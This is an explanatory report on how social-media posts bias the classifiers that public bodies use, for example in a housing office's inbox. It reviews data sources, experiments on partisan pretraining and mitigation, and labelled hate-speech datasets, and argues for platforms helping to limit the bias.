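# Harmful bias from social-media training data in classifiers used by public institutions, and the case for platforms helping to limit it

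## How social-media posts end up in classifiers used by public bodies

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to a category, such as "abusive" or "not abusive". Public bodies use classifiers to sort correspondence, screen online posts and assess people's cases. Many classifiers were trained partly on text and images posted on social platforms such as Reddit, X and Facebook. Some of that material is abusive, much of it comes from an unrepresentative set of people, and the labels researchers attach to it can be systematically wrong. Harmful bias is a systematic difference in errors or treatment that disadvantages some groups.

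Showing that biased posts led to biased government decisions requires separate evidence for three claims: that the data are biased, that the bias reached a particular classifier, and that the classifier changed what a public body did. A dataset full of slurs, for example, is evidence only for the first claim.

### A housing office and its inbox

A hypothetical city housing office receives 10,000 messages a month. Most concern repairs, rent and waiting lists, and about 500 contain threats or abuse aimed at staff. The office buys a classifier that screens each message before a clerk sees it and moves the abusive ones to a separate queue, where replies take three weeks longer.

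The company that built the classifier probably started from a corpus, a collection of text or images for training a model. In pretraining, the first and general stage, the model learns from a very large corpus to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. In fine-tuning, the developer then trains the model further on a much smaller set of examples, such as 50,000 messages that people have marked as abusive or harmless.

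The classifier gives each message a score, perhaps between 0 and 1. Someone, often the vendor, sets a threshold, and every message that scores above it goes to the slow queue. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 helps the office catch more abuse but also delays more tenants who did nothing wrong.

The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the classifier wrongly flags. A low overall rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. Suppose the classifier flags 190 of the 9,500 harmless messages, a rate of 2%. If 1,500 of those harmless messages come from tenants who write in a dialect, and 120 of the 190 wrong flags fall on them, their false positive rate is 8%, compared with 0.9% for everyone else.

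A study that finds different scores for different groups has shown bias in a classifier, but not that anyone was treated worse, because treatment depends on whether a score crosses the threshold. If bias raises a tenant's score from 0.2 to 0.4, a researcher can measure the change, but the message still goes to the ordinary queue. If bias raises the score from 0.75 to 0.85, it crosses the threshold, and the tenant waits three weeks unless a clerk notices and overrules the classifier.

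### Three routes from a post to the classifier

Social-media posts enter classifiers most directly as labelled training data. Researchers collect posts, have people label each one, and train a classifier on the results. The labellers may be crowd workers, language researchers or professional moderators, and *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (Chua, Li and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, points out that they can bring their own biases. The survey also describes a 2018 method in which a classifier learns from a small labelled dataset and then labels a much larger set of posts from a site such as Reddit, which is used to train the final classifier. Errors in the small dataset can then be repeated many times in the larger one without a person reviewing them.

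Posts in a pretraining corpus take a less visible path, because nobody labelled them for any purpose and the model simply learned to predict them. As Chua and colleagues explain, the model learns grammar, facts and biases together, and it can exaggerate the patterns it finds. If men are mentioned more often than women in connection with a profession, for example, it may predict male pronouns for that profession at an even higher rate. A developer can then fine-tune this model into a classifier, or skip the extra training and prompt it with a description of the task, perhaps a few worked examples, and the new message. This second method, called in-context learning, leaves the model unchanged. The housing office could use it to set up a classifier in an afternoon, whose working notion of "abusive" would depend on what earlier training had left in a model that somebody else built for other purposes.

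The third route is indirect, through the small classifiers that developers use to clean their corpora, which also need training data. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) describe in *Dolma* how they built an open corpus of three trillion tokens, much of it from web pages. To remove toxic text, they trained two filters, one for "hate" and one for sexual or other "NSFW" content, on a public set of labelled comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. They then deleted every web sentence that scored above a threshold. Like any classifier, a toxicity filter has false positives, so it also removes some harmless sentences from the large model's training data.

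Other filters select text for quality rather than screen it for abuse. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes scoring web pages for an open model with a classifier whose examples of good text included ELI5, a set of questions and answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The examples of poor text were a sample of ordinary web pages. A page about housing law therefore scores higher, in part, for resembling a Reddit answer.

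Social-media posts can reach a single model by several of these routes. It may have been pretrained on Reddit threads, had other text removed from its pretraining data by a filter trained on labelled comments, and then been fine-tuned on labelled tweets. If it treats some tenants' messages badly, the office will not be able to tell from a list of datasets alone which stage caused the problem.

### How developers get the posts, and how many they use

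Scraping, the oldest method, uses a program that visits web pages as a browser would and copies them. Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers start from, holds over 250 billion pages collected this way since 2007. Platforms also let approved software request posts in bulk, under the platform's terms, through a programming interface, usually called an API. Twitter and Reddit offered this access cheaply for years, and much academic work on hate speech relies on it, but both companies tightened access and raised prices in 2023.

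Licences have filled part of the gap. Particle.news' *Reddit Pushes Low-Capex AI Strategy After Q3 Beat*, an aggregator's summary, names OpenAI and Google as companies that Reddit allows to train on its posts, and Insider Monkey's *Reddit (RDDT) May Walk Away From Google's (GOOGL) $60 Million-a-Year Deal* puts Google's payment at roughly $60 million a year. Reddit reports licensing income as part of "other revenue", which came to $36 million in the third quarter of 2025 according to PPC Land's *reddit hits 116m users as google search traffic remains flat*. Rijo's (2026) *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* reports that it had grown to $48 million a year later, out of total revenue of $895 million. Advertising brought in nearly all the rest. On these figures, Reddit would put little of its income at risk by attaching conditions to its licences, but it also has little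 financial reason to spend much effort on them.

Reddit has gone to court over scraping. In September 2026 Anthropic lost an attempt to keep Reddit's five scraping claims in federal court. The judge found that Reddit's user agreement bound Anthropic and cited an alleged 100,000 visits by its bots, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*. In a separate suit, Reddit accuses SerpApi of scraping its content for sale to the AI firm Perplexity. Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal* reports that a Manhattan judge let most of that case proceed. Reddit also planned to test a version of its site that only logged-in users can read, starting in the last quarter of 2026. Vargas (2026), in *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google*, lists the motives as user engagement, better ad targeting and keeping AI scrapers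 out. None of these motives concerns harmful bias, but a company that can block scrapers and charge for access still has some influence over what developers train on.

Some platforms build models themselves, so they need no one else's permission to use the posts they hold. *In-House Data Harvest* (Dehshiri, 2025) notes that Meta confirmed in September 2024 that it had trained on public Facebook and Instagram text and photos going back to 2007, and that Elon Musk's company xAI bought X in March 2025, gaining direct access to the platform's data. Outside researchers have the least evidence about this kind of training, because there is no licence or crawl for them to inspect.

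For most commercial models, nobody outside the company knows how much of the training data comes from platforms. Soldaini and colleagues complained in 2024 that commercial developers rarely detail their data, and the available descriptions often use categories too broad to show this. *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025) compares several models' data. It lists the data for Meta's Llama 3 as roughly half "general knowledge", a quarter mathematics and reasoning, and the rest code and multilingual text, but gives no proportions for Google's Gemma 2 or Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

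Open projects report widely varying shares of social-media text in their training data. Reddit supplies 89 billion of Dolma's 3,059 billion tokens (2.9%), but 8.6% of its documents, because posts are short. The Falcon models' training data was 5% "conversations", a category that combines Reddit with programming forums, chat logs and YouTube subtitles. A small research mix in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) was about 12% Reddit. According to the breakdown in *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the main pretraining mix of OLMo 2 took papers, mathematics and encyclopedia text from Dolma, but not the Reddit portion.

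The zero on that list understates social media's role, though. OLMo 2's web pages came from a collection that kept only the top tenth as ranked by a quality classifier, which was also trained on ELI5. Any forum thread that a crawler copied also counts as a "web page". Olmo 3's pretraining mix is 76.1% web pages and has no separate entry for social media. In a shorter second stage, on about 100 billion selected tokens, 5.9% of the data consists of Reddit threads from academically relevant forums, which another language model had rewritten as multiple-choice questions. These make up only about 0.1% of the tokens in both stages combined, but the developers included them because they had raised the model's scores on general-knowledge tests in trials, so a source's share of the tokens is a poor guide to its influence.

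### What can be wrong with a post, and who it hurts

"Bias" has a statistical sense and a moral one, and people who work on this subject often switch between them. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist then at the University of Bath, used the statistical sense when she told the BBC that bias "just means that the machine is picking up regularities" (*Are you scared yet?*). A spam filter relies on such regularities, but they become a problem when they put a group of people at a disadvantage.

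Social-media posts can bias a classifier in three ways. First, their content can be harmful, as with abuse, threats, and stereotypes such as a thread that mentions an ethnic group only in connection with theft. Second, their content can be skewed, even when it is polite. If few pensioners post, and those who do rarely write about damp or rent arrears, the training data will contain little that resembles a pensioner's letter to the housing office. Third, the labels attached to posts can be biased. For example, a labeller who does not know a dialect may label a friendly message in it "abusive".

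The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Deleting every slur from a corpus doesn't make up for the missing pensioners, and a labeller who misreads dialect will still misread it after more pensioners are recruited. *Social Data* (Olteanu, Castillo and colleagues, 2019), a long review of research on platform data, draws a similar line between bias at the source and bias that researchers add while collecting and processing data. It counts the norms of each online community among the sources, because people of every kind write differently on different sites. It also separates research about a platform from research that uses platform data to learn about the world outside it. The housing office's classifier is plainly of the second kind, and what counts as abuse in a gaming forum may be a poor guide to what counts as abuse in a letter about a broken boiler.

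A forum's membership and habits skew its posts before any labeller sees them. Chua and colleagues write that "data is neutral" and that humans decide what is safe or unsafe, which is a fair reminder about labels but seems wrong about the posts themselves. Elsewhere in the same survey, they warn that limited coverage of minority groups and some languages can make inequality worse.

Researchers usually distinguish between representational and allocative harms. Representational harms concern how people are portrayed, as when a model that drafts case summaries for clerks describes one group's complaints as aggressive and another's as worried. Allocative harms concern what people receive, such as a late answer, a refused application or an extra investigation. A portrayal can affect an allocation if the clerk believes the summary, but somebody has to check whether it does. One check is to change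 only the name at the bottom of a real message and see whether the score changes. This tests for what Chua and colleagues call counterfactual fairness, which means that the output stays the same when nothing about a person differs except the group they belong to. The office could run the test on a few hundred old messages, and would then still need to see how many of them crossed the threshold.

### Norman

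The best-known demonstration that platform data can spoil a model is an effective stunt from 2018. Pinar Yanardag, Manuel Cebrian and Iyad Rahwan of the MIT Media Lab presented Norman, a model that writes captions for images. They called it the world's first psychopath AI and named it after Norman Bates in *Psycho*. According to MIT Media Lab's *Norman*, the team trained the model on captions from a Reddit forum devoted to documenting death, which they did not name because of its graphic content. They then showed Rorschach-style inkblots to Norman and to a standard captioning model trained on MSCOCO, a common research collection of everyday photographs with captions.

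The standard model captioned one image as a group of birds on a branch, while Norman captioned it as a man being electrocuted. *MIT Scientists Create 'Psychopath' AI Named Norman* (Kessler, 2018) gives two more examples. Norman's caption was a man pulled into a dough machine where the standard model's was a black-and-white photo of a small bird, and a man shot dead in front of his screaming wife where the standard model's was a person holding an umbrella.

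According to a note in AAU's *Meet Norman, the World's First Psychopath AI*, the team used only the captions of Reddit's images of gruesome deaths and, for ethical reasons, paired them with randomly generated inkblots instead of the real images. Kessler and the BBC, however, both wrote that Norman was trained on the images themselves.

If the note describes the training, the pictures carried no information about the captions. Norman's training captions were all about death, so it would have captioned any inkblot with a death. The standard model had been trained on photographs of birds and umbrellas, and it described the inkblots in those terms. The two models therefore differed in their training pictures as well as their text, so the comparison is less controlled than it looks.

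In *Norman*, Rahwan says openly that the team launched the project on April Fools' Day to push an idea "to the extreme" and get the public talking. The team is right that the same general method gives very different output with different data. But it also wrote that when people call an algorithm biased, the data is "often" to blame, and one extreme case cannot show how often that is true.

Norman is also very weak evidence about mixed corpora, which nearly all real systems learn from. All of Reddit makes up 2.9% of Dolma, and a single forum about death would be a tiny fraction of that. A model trained on a few thousand captions about death among millions about birds could describe an inkblot without mentioning death. To measure how much the death captions matter, researchers would need to train models with 1%, 5% and 20% of them and compare the outputs. Norman is not a classifier, and its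 gloomy captions don't single out any particular group of people. A later experiment with partisan Reddit and news corpora is more relevant because it examines how differences in the data affect working classifiers.

However, even a small amount of social-media text can be harmful. If a corpus contains little about a small minority, a forum that despises them might supply only a hundredth of one percent of the tokens and still account for most of the text about them. A developer who looks only at overall shares would miss this. The platform is better placed to notice, because it knows which forums its moderators have warned or closed and which posts they took down.

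Iyad Rahwan told the BBC that engineers "have to find a way of balancing data in some way". Supporters of data-supplier cooperation argue that platforms should do part of this work, because they hold the posts and moderation records and have some control over who may train on them. Platforms would work with researchers to identify, label, document or withhold harmful material. Doing this once at the source could protect people who deal with many different public bodies, most of which cannot inspect the data behind the classifiers they buy.

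## Reddit and news corpora: an experiment that follows bias into two classifiers

Researchers can test whether bias in posts reaches a classifier by training copies of one model on different text, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the classifiers they build from the copies. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) did this in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, using political text from Reddit and from news outlets. They measured how each body of text changed the model's answers to political questions and the errors of two classifiers built from it, one for hate speech and one for misinformation. No public body used the classifiers, so the experiment tests only the claims that the data are biased and that the bias reached a classifier.

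### One model and six corpora

Feng and colleagues started from RoBERTa, a language model that Facebook released in 2019 and trained to guess words blanked out of ordinary text. They gathered left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning corpora from both Reddit and news outlets, six in all. For Reddit, they used existing lists of left- and right-leaning forums, and took forums with no political subject as the centre. For news, they used political-leaning ratings of outlets from the company AllSides. Each Reddit corpus was small, with roughly 800,000 to 950,000 posts averaging 35 to 50 tokens, which is less than a thousandth of the Reddit text in Dolma.

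Before training, the researchers used a hate-speech classifier to remove posts that might be hateful from the corpora, because they did not want to build hateful models. This also makes the results more useful, because any bias found later is bias that toxicity filtering failed to prevent. Some hateful posts presumably got past the classifier, but most of what RoBERTa learned came from text that was not overtly toxic.

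They then continued RoBERTa's pretraining on each corpus separately, which gave them six versions of the model. They did the same with GPT-2, an older text generator from OpenAI, but only for the political test.

### Sixty-two political statements

The Political Compass is an online questionnaire with 62 statements, such as "The rich are too highly taxed." People respond to each statement with one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the site turns the answers into two scores between −10 and 10. The economic score runs from left to right, and the social score runs from liberal to conservative.

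RoBERTa fills in blanks and cannot answer a questionnaire directly, so Feng and colleagues put each statement into a short passage ending "I ___ with this statement" and looked at the words the model rated most likely for the blank. They added up the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "support", did the same for words such as "disagree" and "oppose", and took the larger total as the answer. They counted a lead of more than 0.3 as a strong opinion.

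Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. Left-leaning Reddit text had an especially large effect, taking RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. On average, Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news text moved it by 0.64. News text had the larger effect on the economic score, moving it by 0.90 points compared with 0.61 for Reddit. Feng and colleagues suggest that people on Reddit argue more about social issues while news outlets report more on the economy. Most of the shifts were small, and training for longer on more partisan text did not push RoBERTa to the extremes.

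Scores like these can depend on how the questions are asked. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave the same questionnaire to eight newer models, varying the wording, language and answer format 300 times for each setting. Changing the language alone often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points. They also calculated that a model that always picked the first option, whatever the statement, would score 4.36 on the social scale, which is markedly authoritarian. Feng and colleagues' blank-filling method avoids this problem because it has no list of options, and they found the answers "moderately stable" when they reworded the questions. But the average shift of 0.64 is about as large as the shift a change of language can cause in other models, although the six-point move is far too large to explain that way.

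### The overall scores

In the second half of the experiment, Feng and colleagues took the original RoBERTa and the four versions trained on left- and right-leaning Reddit and news, and fine-tuned all five on the same labelled examples with the same settings. The main hate-speech dataset contained about 160,000 examples, sorted by the group they concerned, and the researchers kept 63,952 of them for testing. The misinformation dataset had 29,556 examples from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, with 5,911 kept for testing.

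The researchers scored the classifiers by balanced accuracy, which is the average of a classifier's accuracy on each of the two categories. A hate-speech classifier that never flagged anything would score 50%, even if most posts were harmless.

| Extra pretraining text | Hate speech (%) | Misinformation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.74 | 88.80 |
| Left-leaning news | 88.75 | 88.61 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 88.78 | 87.84 |
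| Right-leaning news | 88.45 | 86.51 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.34 | 86.01 |

The political text made almost no difference to overall accuracy on hate speech, where the best and worst versions are less than half a point apart. It mattered more for misinformation, where right-leaning Reddit text lowered balanced accuracy from 88.80 to 86.01. That works out to roughly 165 extra mistakes on the test set, or a quarter more than the original RoBERTa made.

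Politics may not account for all of that drop. Training on left-leaning Reddit text also lowered performance by about a point, so some of the drop could come from training on short, informal posts of any kind. Feng and colleagues had a non-political Reddit corpus that could have settled this, but they built no classifier from it. A cleaner comparison is between left- and right-leaning text from the same medium, where the gap is 1.8 points for Reddit and 2.1 for news. The slant of professional news outlets therefore mattered at least as much as the slant of Reddit forums, which weakens any argument that singles out social platforms as the source of the problem.

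The misinformation errors also depended on who had published the claim. According to Feng and colleagues, the left-leaning versions were stricter with right-leaning outlets and more lenient with outlets such as CNN and *The New York Times*, and the right-leaning versions did the opposite. In one example, both left-leaning versions accepted a false claim by Bernie Sanders about water prices in Flint, while both right-leaning versions rejected it. The results for single outlets seem to rest on few cases, though. For the *National Review*, three versions were right in 90.00% of the cases they flagged and the fourth in 81.82%, percentages that would result from nine out of ten and nine out of eleven.

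### Errors by targeted group

The versions differ more on individual groups than on hate speech overall. The next table gives each version's scores on posts about each of ten groups. Feng and colleagues do not name the measure, but the figures match plain accuracy, the percentage of posts the classifier labelled correctly.

| Group | Left news | Left Reddit | Right news | Right Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
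| Black people | 89.93 | 89.84 | 88.81 | 88.03 |
| Muslims | 89.98 | 89.90 | 88.68 | 89.26 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.19 | 89.96 | 88.91 | 88.43 |
| Jews | 89.85 | 89.50 | 89.74 | 89.00 |
| Asian people | 91.55 | 90.66 | 90.62 | 89.72 |
| Latinx people | 91.28 | 91.15 | 89.97 | 89.31 |
| Women | 86.81 | 87.42 | 86.44 | 86.03 |
| Christians | 87.82 | 87.65 | 89.62 | 87.65 |
| Men | 85.63 | 86.20 | 86.93 | 83.69 |
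| White people | 86.22 | 85.13 | 86.35 | 86.86 |

Feng and colleagues say that the left-leaning versions were better at detecting hate speech against minorities, while the right-leaning versions tended to be better at detecting it against dominant groups such as men and white people. Their results support the first claim fairly well. Both left-leaning versions beat both right-leaning ones for Black people, Muslims, LGBTQ+ people, Asian people, Latinx people and women, though not for Jews.

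The second half is weaker. Right-leaning news gave the best score for men, but right-leaning Reddit gave the worst by a wide margin and also tied for last on Christians. White people were the only group for which both right-leaning versions came out ahead, and one of them led by just 0.13 points. Put more simply, right-leaning Reddit text did poorly on nearly every group except white people.

The differences between the best and worst scores are small, mostly one to three points, and below two for nine of the ten groups. Feng and colleagues give no margins of error for the group scores. Their table also omits the original RoBERTa, so it cannot show whether left-leaning text helped or right-leaning text did harm.

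In the "Black" category, the right-leaning and left-leaning Reddit versions differ mainly in how many harmless posts they flag. The researchers report accuracy, precision (the share of flagged posts that really are hateful) and recall (the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags), which are enough to calculate the false positive rates. Out of 1,000 posts in this category, about 302 are hateful. The right-leaning version catches 264 of these and the left-leaning version 263. But the right-leaning version also flags 82 of the 698 harmless posts, a false positive rate of 11.7%, while the left-leaning version flags 62, or 8.9%.

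For posts about white people, the order flips. The right-leaning Reddit version has a false positive rate of 7.0%, and the left-leaning one 10.8%. The two versions seem to have learned different associations with the groups. Different thresholds could not explain the reversal, because a lower threshold would raise the rate for both groups.

Feng and colleagues warn that a biased classifier could leave some people exposed to more abuse, and they show a racist post about Asian people that both right-leaning versions missed. In the aggregate figures, however, the right-leaning Reddit version caught about as much hate against minorities as the others did. Its main fault was flagging harmless posts. In the housing office's inbox, that error would send a polite tenant's message to the slow queue.

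Right-leaning text may not always make a classifier quicker to flag content. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers told models to answer as people with particular political views. Overall accuracy stayed about the same, as in Feng and colleagues' hate-speech results, but in this experiment the left-leaning personas labelled more content as harmful. Playing a role is different from learning from a corpus, and the direction of a bias in one is a poor guide to its direction in the other.

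### Combining the versions

As their main remedy, Feng and colleagues combined the partisan versions' predictions. This ensemble reached a balanced accuracy of 90.21% on hate speech and 90.88% on misinformation, compared with 88.78% and 88.61% for the best single partisan version. It also beat the original RoBERTa by about one and a half points on hate speech and two on misinformation.

The researchers credit the ensemble's improvement to its variety of political perspectives. That may be right, but combining several models usually improves accuracy anyway, because their mistakes partly cancel out. To show that the politics mattered, the researchers would have needed a second ensemble of models without partisan training, and they did not report one. They also give only overall scores for the ensemble, which don't show whether it narrowed the gap in how harmless posts about Black people and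 white people are classified, as a fairness remedy should. An office that adopted the method would have to run several models on every message, and perhaps pay someone to decide when the models give different results.

Feng and colleagues are wary of filtering the corpora, the more obvious remedy, because it risks censorship and excluding people from political debate. They also suggest choosing the extra pretraining text to suit the classifier's task. For example, a detector for white supremacist posts could be further pretrained on text from communities critical of white supremacy.

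### Does repairing the pretrained model repair the classifier?

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, found little support for the idea that removing bias once, from the corpus or the pretrained model, would benefit every later classifier. They too used RoBERTa, with one classifier that guessed people's occupations from online biographies and another that detected toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages.

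Before fine-tuning the pretrained model, the researchers applied an algorithm meant to remove bias from its internal representation of words, added random noise to that representation, and in one condition discarded the pretraining and started from random numbers. The biases in the finished classifiers hardly changed. However strongly the researchers applied the algorithm, the occupation classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography used "he" as one whose biography used "she".

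The labelled examples explained more of the bias than the pretrained model did. In the Wikipedia data, a 10% rise in how often mentions of a group appeared in toxic comments was associated with a 6.3% rise in the false positive rate for that group. A large increase in RoBERTa's negative associations with the group was associated with a rise of only 3.7%. These are correlations, but they suggest that a developer with limited time should look at the labelled data first.

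Pretraining still had an effect, most clearly when the labelled data contained nothing to override it. Steed and colleagues deleted every mention of words such as "gay" and "Jewish" from the Wikipedia comments and retrained the classifier. With an ordinary pretrained RoBERTa, the pattern of bias across groups stayed almost the same, with a correlation of 0.93 between the old and new patterns. Without pretraining, the correlation was only 0.09. One pretrained classifier labelled the word "gay" on its own as toxic. Steed and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa learned this from insults on the web.

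This makes the conflict with Feng and colleagues smaller than it looks. Steed and colleagues altered a model's internal numbers, while Feng and colleagues altered the training text, and an algorithm that lowers a bias score may leave in place much of what a model learned from its text. The effect sizes are also compatible, since with identical labelled data, Feng and colleagues' partisan text moved most group scores by only a point or two.

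Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, reported more encouraging results for correcting bias early. Their team included researchers at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, so the paper is also a small example of a platform company and a university working together on the problem. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on one labelled dataset while correcting for bias, discarded the final classification layer, and then fine-tuned the rest on a second dataset without correction. One of their corrections penalises the model when deleting a word such as "Muslim" would change its score a lot.

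To measure the result, they used about 77,000 template sentences that mention various groups. They took the gap between each group's false positive rate and the overall rate, ignored whether it was positive or negative, and added up the gaps:

$$\sum_{z} \left| \mathrm{FPR}_z - \mathrm{FPR}_{\text{overall}} \right|$$

Here *z* stands for a group, and a lower total is better. A classifier trained directly on posts from Gab, a platform popular with the far right, had a total of 20.0. The total fell to 12.2 when Jin and colleagues started from a model they had corrected on posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront.

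That overstates the effect of the correction. Training on Stormfront without correction lowered the total to 14.0, so most of the improvement came from the extra training. Correcting for bias directly on the Gab data lowered the total much further, to 4.2. The pattern was similar with the two datasets swapped.

Their result for dialect is more encouraging. Starting from a corrected model raised the share of tweets in African American English that the classifier treated as harmless from 78.8% to 81.2%, whereas direct correction lowered it slightly. (They counted all of these tweets as harmless, since few tweets are toxic.) But on a task of matching pronouns to occupations, the gender gap was larger than with no early repair, and when they tried to correct for several biases at once, one pair of datasets gave poor results. Jin and colleagues say that early repair does not rival correcting the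 final classifier, but they recommend it because it takes fewer resources and does not require every developer to collect sensitive data about users.

Steed and colleagues thought their results tended to support this work, since Jin and colleagues' repair also involves fine-tuning on labelled examples. Both studies therefore suggest that the labelled data is the best place to intervene. If so, platforms could do more to limit bias in a fine-tuned classifier by sharing well-checked moderation labels than by removing posts from a general corpus.

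### Prompted classifiers and newer models

All of this assumes that someone fine-tunes the model. A prompted classifier has no large labelled dataset to outweigh what the model learned earlier. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024) tested Mistral, Falcon and Llama models by asking them which of two occupations a pronoun referred to. The models' original gender biases were highly correlated with their biases after prompting, even when the prompt told them to be fair. Adding 3 to 30 worked examples did not significantly change the correlation.

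In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) found correlations of at least 0.90 as they varied the examples in the prompt. None of the prompts they tried for reducing bias worked consistently across models, tasks and groups. They call it "dangerous" to assume from earlier work that biases do not transfer. Steed and colleagues' finding may therefore hold for fine-tuned classifiers but not for prompted ones, which would make the pretraining corpus more important to public bodies than it was in 2022. The evidence is still indirect, because solving a pronoun puzzle is a very different task from sorting letters about damp.

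Newer evidence also supports the first link, from corpus to model. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) compared the political stances in the training data of open models, including Falcon and Olmo 3, with the stances the models expressed, and found a correlation of 0.88 across eight policy issues. This supports Feng and colleagues' experiment but does not replicate it, because the researchers did not retrain any models. Eight issues is also a small sample.

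The closest thing to an update of the whole experiment is a September 2026 study by Debevc and colleagues. They took the hate-speech dataset that Feng and colleagues had used, selected equal numbers of hateful and harmless posts about the same ten groups, and gave them to eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families. They prompted each model to answer from a political position, such as the libertarian left or the authoritarian right, rather than training it on partisan text. They then compared each model's scores with and without the persona.

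Debevc and colleagues also found a political effect, but a weak one. Personas that moved a model by several points on the Political Compass changed the probability it gave to "hateful" by at most 0.13. Model size and the group under attack mattered more. Debevc and colleagues have not yet reported whether a model's political position predicts which groups it serves badly, which was Feng and colleagues' central claim, so the newer work neither confirms nor refutes the pattern in the table above.

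The models did, however, clearly treat groups unequally. With no persona, all eight were best at separating hateful from harmless posts when the posts concerned LGBTQ+ people or Christians, and worst when they concerned women or Black people. Averaged over the models, a hateful post scored higher than a harmless one 69% of the time for LGBTQ+ people and 57% of the time for women, where guessing would give 50%. The fine-tuned RoBERTa models did much better, although they are older and far smaller, which again shows how much a classifier gains from labelled examples.

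A model could be good at telling hateful posts about a group from harmless ones and still flag many of the harmless ones. The largest Gemma model caught 96% of the hateful posts about LGBTQ+ people, but it also flagged about two thirds of the harmless ones, which gave it a precision of 0.59. It flagged about a quarter of the harmless posts about Christians. A stronger model might do better, but an office that used this one with a simple prompt would delay harmless messages far more often when tenants mention being gay than when they mention their church.

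## Labelled tweets: why hate-speech classifiers flag dialects and identity words

Labelled examples shaped the fine-tuned classifiers described above more than pretraining did, so faults in those examples matter a lot. Researchers have studied these faults most closely in datasets of tweets. Classifiers trained on these datasets tend to flag harmless posts that mention certain groups or are written in certain dialects.

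*Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review* (Vidgen and Derczynski, 2020) examined 63 public datasets for training abuse classifiers. Thirty-nine used Twitter, largely because the platform made its posts easy to collect. Three datasets dominated the field. Dataset creators suggested in only three of the 63 cases that labellers had seen the whole conversation around a post.

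### The Davidson dataset

Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, created one of the three dominant datasets. They searched Twitter for terms from Hatebase, a public list of words and phrases that internet users had identified as hate speech. They then collected 85.4 million tweets from the 33,458 users who had tweeted these terms, and drew a random sample of about 25,000 tweets that contained a listed term. At least three crowd workers labelled each sampled tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hateful, or neither, and the majority choice became its label.

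The released file has 24,783 tweets: 1,430 labelled hate speech (5.8%), 19,190 offensive (77.4%) and 4,163 neither (16.8%). These proportions reflect the word list far more than Twitter itself, where one estimate puts abusive tweets at between 0.1% and 3%, depending on the type of abuse. Some of the harmless tweets were collected only because they contained "charlie" or "bird", which were on Hatebase's list. The file therefore contains very few ordinary messages for a classifier to learn from.

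The researchers told the workers to consider context and not to treat any word, however offensive, as proof of hate speech, but suspected that some skimmed anyway. One tweet labelled as hate speech called for a boycott of a sports team over its racist name. The researchers' classifier had an overall precision of 0.91 but only 0.44 for hate speech, so most of the tweets it gave that label were not hateful by the workers' majority vote. Its errors included a tweet in which a gay man welcomed the casting of an openly queer actor.

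Davidson and colleagues added the "offensive" category so that everyday swearing would not count as hate speech, but later users of the dataset often remove it. *Efficient Hate Speech Detection* (Abusaqer, Saquer and Shatnawi, 2025) follows other recent work in merging "offensive" with "hate speech", which makes 83.2% of the tweets "hateful". A quoted rap lyric and a racist threat then have the same label, and a classifier that labelled every tweet hateful would be right 83% of the time.

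### How a harmless word becomes a warning sign

An invented example shows how a classifier can pick up a false association from accurate labels. A developer has 10,000 comments, of which 1,000 are toxic. The word "gay" occurs in 60 of the toxic comments and 40 of the harmless ones. A classifier that relied on this word alone would estimate the chance that a comment containing it is toxic as

$$P(\text{toxic} \mid \text{gay}) = \frac{60}{60 + 40} = 0.6$$

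The estimate applies equally to "I am gay" and to an insult. An average comment has a 10% chance of being toxic, and the word makes that look six times as likely. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would flag all 40 harmless comments that contain "gay". These are only 0.4% of the 9,000 harmless comments, so the overall false positive rate would still look very good.

Real classifiers weigh many words together. A long comment usually contains evidence besides the identity word, but a sentence as short as "I am gay" contains almost none.

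Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, documented this effect at Jigsaw, a Google sister company. They had trained a classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, and early versions gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. Since 9.6% of the comments in their test set were toxic, these figures imply a probability very close to the invented one:

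$$\frac{0.03 \times 0.096}{0.005} \approx 0.58$$

The same calculation gives about 48% for "queer" but 11% for "black", which is close to the average for all comments. The size of the problem depends on the word, so a developer who checked only a few groups could miss it.

The remedy was to add harmless examples. In the invented case, 500 more harmless comments containing "gay" would lower the estimate to 60 out of 600, or 10%. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 Wikipedia passages that contained the affected words, and matched them to the comments by length because toxic comments tend to be short. They then tested the classifier on 77,000 template sentences, using the same sum of false-positive gaps as Jin and colleagues. The sum fell by 29%, whereas adding the same number of random passages raised it by 5%. Accuracy on ordinary comments hardly changed.

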